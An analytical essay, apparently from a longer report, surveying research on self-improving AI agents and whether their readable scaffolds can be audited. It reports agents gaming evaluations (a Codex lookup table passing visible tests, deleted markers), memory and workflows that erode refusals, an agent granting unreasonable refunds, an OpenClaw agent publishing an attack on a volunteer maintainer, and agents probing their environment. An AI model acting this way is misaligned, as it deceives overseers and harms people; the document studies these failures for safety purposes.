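In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt that turns failures into proposals, and the agent couldn't change it. The prompt was designed for coding and worked badly elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot, and its median score on both tasks was zero.

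*Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, removes that restriction. One part of a hyperagent solves tasks and another modifies the program. Both are in the same code, so the modifying part can rewrite itself. Its starting instruction was just to modify any part of the codebase, followed by the location of the files. An auditor reading that instruction now learns almost nothing about what the agent will try.

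The hyperagents' median score rose from 0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robot rewards. Part of the gain on paper review came from learning to answer in the required format. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompt people had rewritten for these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant. The evolved modifying part also worked on a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced graders that improved by 0.620, while the original modifying part produced no improvement. The system had apparently learned something general about how to improve agents, and people could read the code that contained what it learned.

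Some of that code makes auditing easier. Without being told to, hyperagents built tools to track their performance and files to store their conclusions. In one entry, an agent noted that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers, blamed an earlier change for overcorrecting, and set a target of rejecting 55% to 65% next time. A reader of that file would know the agent's goal and what it planned to try next, as the audit claim requires. However, the agent kept these notes by choice, and nothing in its instructions would stop a later version from dropping them. Notes can also add risk, since agents may become less safe as they build up memory and tools.

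The agent could not change the model, the tasks, the code that scored the answers, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. This time Zhang and colleagues give safety as a reason for the restrictions, along with preventing the agent from gaming its evaluation and keeping runs comparable. They ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general internet access and with limits on time and memory. They also logged every prompt, tool call and code change, and hid the final test tasks from the agents.

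In a side experiment, the agents could also edit the rule for picking parents. The rule initially picked parents at random, and in each round the newest agent chose them using its own version of the rule. In every run, the agents soon added a bonus for archive members with few children, much like h in the original formula. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased the weight on exploration by 40% when scores stopped varying.

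People can still read a rule like that, but a calculation like the one for agents A and B might be out of date a round later. An auditor would have to reread the rule every time it changed and work out why the agent changed it. The rules also differed from run to run, so understanding one wouldn't be enough to explain the next. The average test score was 0.491 with the editable rule, 0.428 with random picks and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. These differences could be due to chance, but developers have no performance reason yet to let agents edit the rule. Zhang and colleagues still list this as a promising direction for future work.

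They also warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". In their view, safety will increasingly depend on the quality of evaluations, not only on the system's transparency. The removed markers support this, since every line of that agent's code was readable and the evaluation still ranked it first.

### How often does a readable loop reward the wrong thing?

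One agent gaming one test could be an isolated case. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, measured how common the problem is. Despite the title, the agents improved other programs rather than their own code. But the loop had the same structure, in which a model proposes an edit, the loop scores it, and high-scoring programs become the starting points for more edits.

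Three models worked on 43 tasks to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, and a private test then measured whether the kernel also sped up the training of a whole neural network. The models also worked on 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, where the agent saw its score on only some of the test cases. Each run lasted 100 steps. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the private one didn't.

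By that definition, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were hacks. On the kernel tasks, the gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This is worrying for open-ended search because it is supposed to keep running.

The definition is broad, though. A kernel that is faster only in isolation may be an honest attempt whose speedup didn't carry over, so these figures shouldn't be read as rates of cheating. Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reprints the study, makes the distinction clearer. In it, agents build whole programs, such as databases and compilers, and hidden tests then combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together, and the code contained no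 bad intent for an inspector to find.

Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own search for signs of hacking. When the review ran after every improvement in the visible score, hacking on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ALE-Bench, hacking rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review. Self-review therefore doesn't look like a reliable replacement for human auditors.

The clearest exploit in *SpecBench* came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search loop chose the table over the real compiler by following a simple, fully readable rule exactly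 as written. Unlike the marker edit, this exploit would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file.

### A search that became more honest

Hacking doesn't always get worse as a search goes on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of its own research agent. People chose a fixed outer selection rule, which keeps whichever version earns the best grade on data that the agent under test never sees.

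In one eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernel tasks that weren't used to select the rewrites. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for an agent their company's engineers had developed over two years. There were only 38 cases, so the last agent and the human-built one differ by about three. The fall from 55% is more convincing, although it comes from a single run. Hidden grades are a plausible explanation, since gains that exist only in the visible score don't improve them, but the experiment didn't test this.

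The final agent also patched one task's scoring script so that a single failed test case no longer crashed it completely. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is encouraging, but it also seems to mean that the agent's code could affect its own grading. The patch made the measurement more accurate, whereas the agent's change in the marker incident defeated it. A reviewer could tell the two changes apart only by knowing what the altered code was for.

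Srikanth and colleagues call the evolved agents complex and difficult to interpret, even though they consist of ordinary code and prompts. They can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking, or which parts of the code still do anything. For example, the final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. The rule penalises each candidate according to how far its score is from the median of the top candidates. Someone reading the code would probably take this for a working safeguard, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the test runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

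## Do notes, tools and workflows that people can read stay safe, and can they be repaired?

Besides changing its code, an agent running an open-ended search collects notes on what worked, writes tools for later use and sometimes rearranges the steps it follows in a task. People can read all of these. If the argument for scaffolds is right, that should make them easier to keep safe than weights, or at least easier to repair when they go wrong.

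Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran experiments on both. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself make it harmful in ways nobody intended. They treat an agent as four parts (model, memory, tools and workflow), written together as θ. After each task, an update rule f changes one or more of them:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it got. Designers usually choose f to raise performance over many tasks, so the rule doesn't protect safety unless someone adds a safeguard.

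### Notes about ordinary work

The first memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts and adds the summaries to later prompts. The weights of its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change while the agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of the requests without its summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

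The notes came from fixing bugs, so a reviewer searching them for dangerous content would probably have found none. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the notes' effect. The prompt that contained them also included an instruction to learn from previously successful strategies, and that instruction or the extra length may have caused part of the drop.

A second experiment gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a bad action had usually earned high ratings. After reading a medical record that favoured reassuring patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In one run, GPT-5 chose the unsafe action in 14 of 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the records, no model ever chose the unsafe action. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so these rates measure the harm a misleading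 memory can do, not how often agents build one themselves.

In one experiment, a customer-service agent built its memory from scratch over 100 rounds with simulated customers and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. In a similar case, an agent with a skewed memory issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy.

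Ten queries is a small test, but the episode shows a strength and a weakness of readable memory. People could trace the collapse to a single event, which would be very hard to do with weights. However, the entry recorded only a refund and a happy customer, and an auditor who approved the memory at round 50 would have been wrong about the agent ten rounds later.

### A workflow that looked harmless

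AFlow is a program that searches for better workflows. Shao and colleagues started it with a one-step workflow, in which the model Qwen2.5-72B answered a coding question, and ran it for 20 rounds. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and then chose among them. Accuracy on ordinary coding problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On 160 malicious requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

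Nothing in this workflow mentions safety or looks suspicious. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to pick more detailed answers. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

A rough calculation shows how much damage such a preference could do. Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the last step picks any answer that isn't a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

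0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because attempts by one model are not really independent. Still, an auditor could have done this calculation before the workflow ran, but only if they had thought to ask how "try three times and pick the best" affects refusals.

Notes did similar damage to the same model. With a memory built from coding tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

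### Safe tools in the wrong place

Shao and colleagues tested tools by giving agents pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write a reusable tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive with a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. They didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for every task, so it isn't clear how much of the unsafe behavior came from reusing tools.

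In about half of the failures (31.0 of the 65.5 percentage points), the tool was secure but the agent used it without a necessary check, so reading the tool would not have revealed a fault. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, which was adequate for that job. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

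Agents also take in tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, even though its prompt contained the full code. When the prompt also told it to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. If people automate some of the reading of an agent's text, as Cotton-Barratt hopes they can, the automated reader may likewise miss problems it isn't asked to look for.

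### Are weights any safer?

The experiments on weights used Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results. All four versions' safety scores on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, so regular testing would be more likely to catch it than to catch a sudden collapse like the refund agent's. Inspecting the training data would not have helped, because Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in it.

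Two of the versions were also tested on the 160 malicious requests. The refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller version and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger. The smaller version's drop of 30.7 points matches that of AFlow's workflow, though the match means little because the models differed. Still, these results give no reason to think that readable parts stay safe better than weights do, so the case for keeping the search in a scaffold has to depend more on repair.

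### How well did the repairs work?

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of damage. They trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of safe examples to repair its weights. They told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, and they told the workflow's choosing step to avoid unsafe answers.

| What had changed | Test | Before | After the change | After the repair | Share of loss regained |
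|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Notes (SE-Agent) | Refusals, malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals, malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Retraining gained the fewest points but undid the largest share of the damage. This is weak evidence against scaffolds because the comparison is poor. The model repaired by retraining had lost only 18 safe answers out of 400, and it regained 13. Nobody tried to repair the two versions that had almost stopped refusing malicious requests. The models also ranged from 7 billion to 480 billion parameters. A fair test would use two copies of one model, store the same experience as notes in one and train it into the other, then spend equal effort repairing each.

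The better evidence for scaffolds is that repairing the notes took less work and was more precise than retraining the model. Retraining needed extra computation, an outside dataset and human supervision. The repair took a short instruction, and SE-Agent still solved 60% of 50 software problems afterwards, the same as before.

Deleting all the notes fully restores the agent that refused 99.4% of requests, but it also discards what the agent learned. Without notes, SE-Agent solved only 46% of those problems. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights could undo training just as completely, with a similar loss of learning. But notes are separate entries, so someone could delete the record of the bad refund and keep the rest. There is no comparably simple way to do that with weights. However, Shao and colleagues didn't test deleting single entries, and deleting a faulty note is different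 from removing an agent's drive to explore.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) gives newer evidence on the trade-off between safety and usefulness. With memory off, GPT-5.5 took no unsafe actions but also completed none of the tasks. With notes that no longer showed their source, it acted unsafely in 54.3% of cases and completed 52.0% of tasks. Adding correct structured labels to the same notes cut unsafe actions to 1.4% and raised completed tasks to 56.3%. This is probably the most encouraging result for repairing a memory, because the labels prevented nearly all the unsafe actions without any notes being deleted. But the benchmark supplied the correct labels, which a deployed agent would have to produce itself. Even with correct labels, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, still acted unsafely in 33.1% of cases.

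Instructions alone look weaker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and concluded that safety reminders in prompts give "only superficial protection" against this kind of drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that blocking bad actions from outside usually leaves in place the memory or workflow that led to them. A filter on refunds would stop the payments, but the agent would keep trying to make them until someone found and removed the memory entry behind them.

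### Searching for safer scaffolds

Developers could also search for scaffolds that are safe from the start. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) began with seven hand-designed scaffolds, including one in which copies of a model debate each other. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds by modifying or combining earlier ones. The program grouped similar designs and kept those that no other design in the group beat on one of two scores without losing on the other. The scaffolds ran on GPT-4o mini, whose weights never changed.

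In "blue" mode, the search rewarded both task performance and safety. It ran for 20 generations on each of three benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The safest hand-designed scaffold responded safely to 40.8% of attack prompts.

| Benchmark | Best task score, hand-designed | Task score, chosen scaffold | Safety, chosen scaffold | Helpfulness, chosen scaffold |
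|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% across two runs in which safety more than doubled and one in which it rose by about a fifth. Their claim that capability held steady or improved is fair for MMLU and GPQA, but the DROP scaffold scored 16 points below the best hand-designed one. Even so, the results are strong evidence that editing a scaffold can change how safely an agent behaves without changing its model.

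Rosser and Foerster also found that some scaffolds raised their safety scores by refusing any question outside their domain, and they excluded these when choosing the best designs. One scaffold in the GPQA run scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers, the design with the highest automatic score had gamed the test.

In "red" mode, the search ran for ten generations and rewarded both task performance and unsafe answers. The most harmful scaffold it found gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of attack prompts, compared with 76.8% for the worst hand-designed one. Its DROP score of 67.7 was ordinary, so its task performance would not have revealed the problem. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, since this search ran for half as many generations as the search for safe scaffolds.

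The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Each of the two harm figures has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Two of the paper's tables also give inconsistent results for a hand-designed scaffold that assigns roles to copies of the model. It scored 18.0% for safety in one table and 46.4% for harm in the other, although the questions were the same and the two figures should add up to 100%. If the safety figure is right, the red search found nothing worse than this hand-designed scaffold.

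When Rosser and Foerster rewarded task performance alone, safety barely changed. AFlow's search also rewarded only performance, but it removed most refusals. So optimising a scaffold for performance sometimes makes it less safe, but these few runs can't establish how often.

### Readable and understood

A part of a scaffold is readable if people can follow each line. They understand it if they can also predict what the agent will do because of it. Any programmer could read AFlow's workflow, but someone who approved it without thinking about refusals had not understood it. The audit claim, that people can tell what an agent's goal is and what it will try next, holds only if people understand the scaffold.

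To predict what a note will do, a reader also has to know which model will use it. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same kind of skewed medical records as Gemini 2.5 Pro and told the user with the gunshot wound to call emergency services. It explained that the low ratings for sending patients to hospital probably came from cases that weren't emergencies. Someone reading only the records could not have known which model would follow them.

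Experiments can help when reading a change doesn't reveal its effect, but only if the effect is large enough to detect. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) examined systems that repeatedly revise how they use memory and keep the revisions that seem to help. In three runs, 33 of the 60 accepted revisions changed the score by less than the normal variation between repeated tests. A developer could read one of these 33 revisions and see its score without knowing whether it had any effect.

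Rosser and Foerster scored their scaffolds only by their outward behavior, which they call a key limitation. They didn't test whether a person could tell the safest scaffold from the most harmful one by reading the code, though that experiment would be easy to run.

### A personality file and a public attack

An incident from February 2026 offers a rough test of whether people can predict an agent's behavior by reading its text. OpenClaw is software for running agents that stay active and act on their own. Each agent has a file, SOUL.md, that describes its personality in plain English and becomes part of its prompt at the start of every session.

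An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, as he explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent then published a blog post attacking him and, according to Willison (2026), left a link to it on the closed pull request.

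The agent's anonymous operator later released the file, which Shambaugh printed in full in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI.

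If the agent did act alone, someone reading the file could have predicted its tone better than its action. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down, so a reader would expect rude, stubborn replies. But it also includes an instruction to choose "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" begins with not being an asshole. Few readers would have predicted that the agent would research a volunteer and publish 1,100 words against him. Shambaugh finds the connection between the file and the attack easy to see, but he read the file after the attack, and he also calls the file remarkably unremarkable.

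Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a controlled study, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, which ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's personality file predicted its style well. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one designed to explain things averaged 261. An argumentative agent used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent.

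Other behaviour was harder to predict. In an experiment with four agents, the one that posted in the most communities had instructions to check every action for accuracy and safety, and no memory between sessions. The one that posted in the fewest had the same caution and a full memory. Changing the model while keeping the files the same also raised the average length from 96 words to 216. That is relevant to MJ Rathbun, whose operator switched between models from several companies. Wilson and colleagues ran only one agent per configuration, so some of these differences may be chance.

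Comparing MJ Rathbun's file with the default would have given an auditor a better warning than reading it alone. The default file that Wilson and colleagues print includes instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's file has neither instruction. Their copy of the default comes from a version of OpenClaw released after the attack, so the earlier default may have differed.

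SOUL.md was also only part of the text that steered the agent. In separate messages, the operator had told it to look for bugs across scientific projects, set its own reminders and blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The habit of publishing without approval came from these messages, and an auditor who had only the file would have missed it.

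It is also unclear who wrote the file. Its last line invites the agent to update it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, which may have influenced its edits, although Liu and colleagues monitored OpenClaw agents there and found that their safety didn't necessarily get worse. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history before the operator came forward. But the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, and Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice that this made its internal structure unrecoverable. The file may have changed many times, but people have only the final version and no archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

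Repairing the file would have been easy. The agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, and the operator kept it running for six days afterwards. The operator says that when the agent reported the angry reactions, the only correction it received was "you should act more professional".

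## Does removing the scaffold remove the drive to explore?

If a model explores only because its prompt asks for novelty, deleting that request should end the exploration. If the model also has its own tendency to look for new things, that tendency will remain. The personality file of the agent MJ Rathbun had lines about not standing down. Similarly, deleting them would have made the agent less combative only to the extent that they caused its behaviour.

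### How a model could have the tendency already

Imitation and selection in training, two of the sources of agency that Cotton-Barratt identified, could also give a model a drive to explore. Through imitation, a model in an open-ended situation might act as an explorer or scientist in its training text would.

Reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks may reward exploring a codebase before editing it, even if nobody planned that. Some developers reward exploration deliberately. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity bonus to the training of agents that work with images and text, but the agents got distracted when the bonus was too large.

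Finally, developers could train a model on records of earlier scaffolded runs, such as Voyager's logs. Those records usually contain the prompt to explore, which could make the learned tendency hard to detect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt telling them to be malicious and evil. When tested without a system prompt, they rarely behaved maliciously. The prompt "You are evil" brought the behaviour back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, even secure code, did so to some degree. Nobody ran that experiment on exploration, but a model trained on Voyager's logs might seem to have no drive to explore until a user writes "have a look around".

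### A removal test, step by step

A removal test runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the parts of the scaffold that ask for exploration. A good version would go like this:

1. Decide in advance which behaviours count. Candidates are the number of different activities an agent starts, the tasks it sets itself, the files it opens that its task doesn't require, and its attempts to reach things outside its workspace. Rereading the same file shouldn't count.
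2. Run the full scaffold many times and record how often each behaviour occurs.
3. Delete the code that selects for novelty and the sentences that ask for it. Keep the model, the tools and the number of calls the same, and make the message that keeps the loop running as neutral as possible.
4. Start with empty memory files, since notes from earlier exploration could prompt more of it.
5. Use an environment that changes only when the agent acts, as Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, did. Otherwise an apparent burst of curiosity may be a response to a new file or message.
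6. Test the agent both with and without an assigned task. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts choosing its own work when its user has been away for 30 minutes. Deleting that trigger would end those sessions, but the model might still take detours during assigned work.
7. Try several prompts that resemble the deleted one, in case the tendency is dormant.
8. Repeat everything with a version of the model from before its training as an agent.

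Step 8 is the hardest. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) point out that base models, which have only learned to continue text, can't operate as agents. A workable substitute might be a version of the model that can follow instructions and use tools but hasn't yet been trained on long tasks, though usually only the developer has one.

A simple summary is the retained share, the rate of a behaviour after the deletion divided by its rate before. A share near 0 means the scaffold supplied nearly all of the behaviour, and a share near 1 means the deleted parts hardly mattered. The comparison with the earlier version helps explain where the remaining behaviour came from.

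| Trained model after deletion | Earlier version after deletion | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stops exploring | Stops exploring | The scaffold supplied the drive |
| Keeps exploring | Stops exploring | Agent training put a tendency in the weights |
| Keeps exploring | Keeps exploring | The tendency is older than agent training, or something left in the scaffold still invites exploration |
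| Stops exploring | Keeps exploring | Agent training suppressed the tendency |

If the trained model stops exploring but starts again under a similar prompt, the deletion only hid the tendency.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would use a stricter standard for what to count in step 1. They call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, and keeps what it learns. On their view, an agent that tries ten things at random is only sampling. Their standard is sensible for research on curiosity, but step 1's looser count suits a safety test better, because opening a password file at random is as much of a problem as opening it out of curiosity. Their caution about negative results does apply here, since when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, they conclude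 only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents follow up on useful things they didn't expect to find. They put the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email), it was a command documented with the words "returns the complete solution to this task". Three models attempted each task ten times. The researchers counted a solution as discovered if the file or command appeared in the agent's output, and as interacted with if the agent then tried to read, run or call it.

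| Benchmark | Attempts with discovery | Attempts with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent trained not to cheat might leave such a file alone, in which case a low rate would be a good sign. To check for this, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' written reasoning each time an agent found the solution but didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and fewer than 5% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. In most cases, the agent never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and then continued without it. The agents could use a solution when given it directly. With the solution in the task prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 76% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 45% without it.

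One part of the study works as a small removal test. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37.1% of attempts when its prompt included instructions to explore and to investigate every file it found. When those instructions were removed, the rate fell to 23.1%, about 62% of the original rate.

The rate per attempt also understates what an agent will do in a long search. If an agent interacts with the solution in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that a random sample of k attempts includes at least one interaction is

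interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that opens the file in two of ten attempts has an interaction@1 of 20%, but its interaction@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Without the exploration instructions, gpt-oss-120b opened the file at least once in ten attempts on 56% of tasks. A process that never stops gives a weak tendency many chances to appear.

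This is only a partial test. The agent had an assigned task, so opening a file called solution.sh may have been ordinary problem-solving. The test also lacked an earlier version of the model for comparison.

Engländer and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to training, because agents ignored most solutions even under the best settings the team found. They support this by training copies of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on different data. A copy trained on AppWorld's narrow set of tasks used the solution command at least once in ten attempts on 27% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 42% for a copy trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. Training data therefore matters, but the settings mattered at least as much where the agents interacted most. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning budget from low to high increased its interaction rate from 11% to 37%. On SWE-Bench,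 giving it a file-editing tool cut the rate from 17% to 11%. A scaffold can therefore change how much an agent explores even if it contains no instructions about exploration.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

The strongest evidence that removing the scaffold removes the drive to explore comes from a small model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent around Qwen3-4B that proposes a task, solves it and stores a summary for the next run. The agent didn't look through its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. The tasks it proposed resembled programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker. The request to explore therefore came from the scaffold, while the model's training probably determined which tasks it proposed. Nachkov and colleagues describe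 this behavior but don't count it, so we can't calculate how much exploration remains without the scaffold.

Kozachek and Srivastava put ten models, mostly small or older ones, in four simulated public-service offices with prompts such as "Do what you want." In 80.3% of these open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it reached the turn or time limit. It produced something or set itself a task in only 18.7%. Nearly all the agents read the office records, but across the whole study they used more than a quarter of their turns to reread files.

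Results also varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B did in 90% of runs, although over half of its runs ended with only boilerplate. This suggests the weights have a large influence. The comparison doesn't test removal, however, because the 18.7% combines two prompts that don't mention exploration with one that asks for it.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose which of six potions to attempt, without knowing that they would later be tested on all the recipes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B picked easy potions and repeated their choices more often than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 scored better than people during the game but much worse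 on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as well as a person. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants made little difference, so adding instructions to the prompt doesn't reliably increase exploration.

A scaffold can also limit exploration. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that self-initiated activity stayed low among long-running agents in an open environment. The developers responded by changing the system around the models, including removing instructions against autonomy.

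In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each for ten cycles, feeding each cycle's output into the next. The more capable models were busier. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent invented a search algorithm based on ant trails, wrote code for it and found four bugs by working through the code in text. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. The agents had the same instructions, so the difference in what they did probably came from the weights.

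Szeider's prompt told the agents that they had no task, but it also called them "designed for continuous exploration", so his study can't show what agents do without that encouragement to explore. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. That is mildly reassuring, but the study had only 18 short runs, and the agents could do little except store notes and message the operator.

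### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came closest to a removal test on a highly capable model. They gave coding agents a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left them there for 30 hours. Each agent had a personality file containing the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 climbed hills, built towers, drew pictures with the cubes and tested the island's physics. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known.

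Cloos and colleagues then ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the personality file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full personality file but did far fewer kinds of activities, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. Those models also ran in different coding tools, which may explain part of the gap.

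Opus 4.7 kept exploring after the request for curiosity was deleted, but other parts of the scaffold still encouraged exploration. Whenever an agent stopped, it received the automatic message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Its notes template had places for techniques and for untested hypotheses, along with what would confirm them. An hourly reset also kept the agents active, since in earlier trials they had begun idling after a few hours. With only five runs and a fixed list of activities, the comparison could have missed a moderate drop in exploration.

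Text also continued to influence the search. One agent wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours.

The early trials also show why a removal test needs a sealed environment. Before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents, some read the source code of their world, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, which could change how they behave.

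### How much comes from the model?

The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much exploration depends on the scaffold. In the small Qwen model, the decision to look around came almost entirely from the prompt. In gpt-oss-120b, about 62% of one exploratory behaviour remained without the instructions. In Opus 4.7, the personality file did not visibly change the range of activities. In all the long runs without a task, the model kept going because the scaffold repeatedly called it.

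Removing the scaffold may work less well as models improve. Cloos and colleagues had another model score how playful the agents' activities were, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.5, also a strong model, did little on the island, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference, and training probably matters too.

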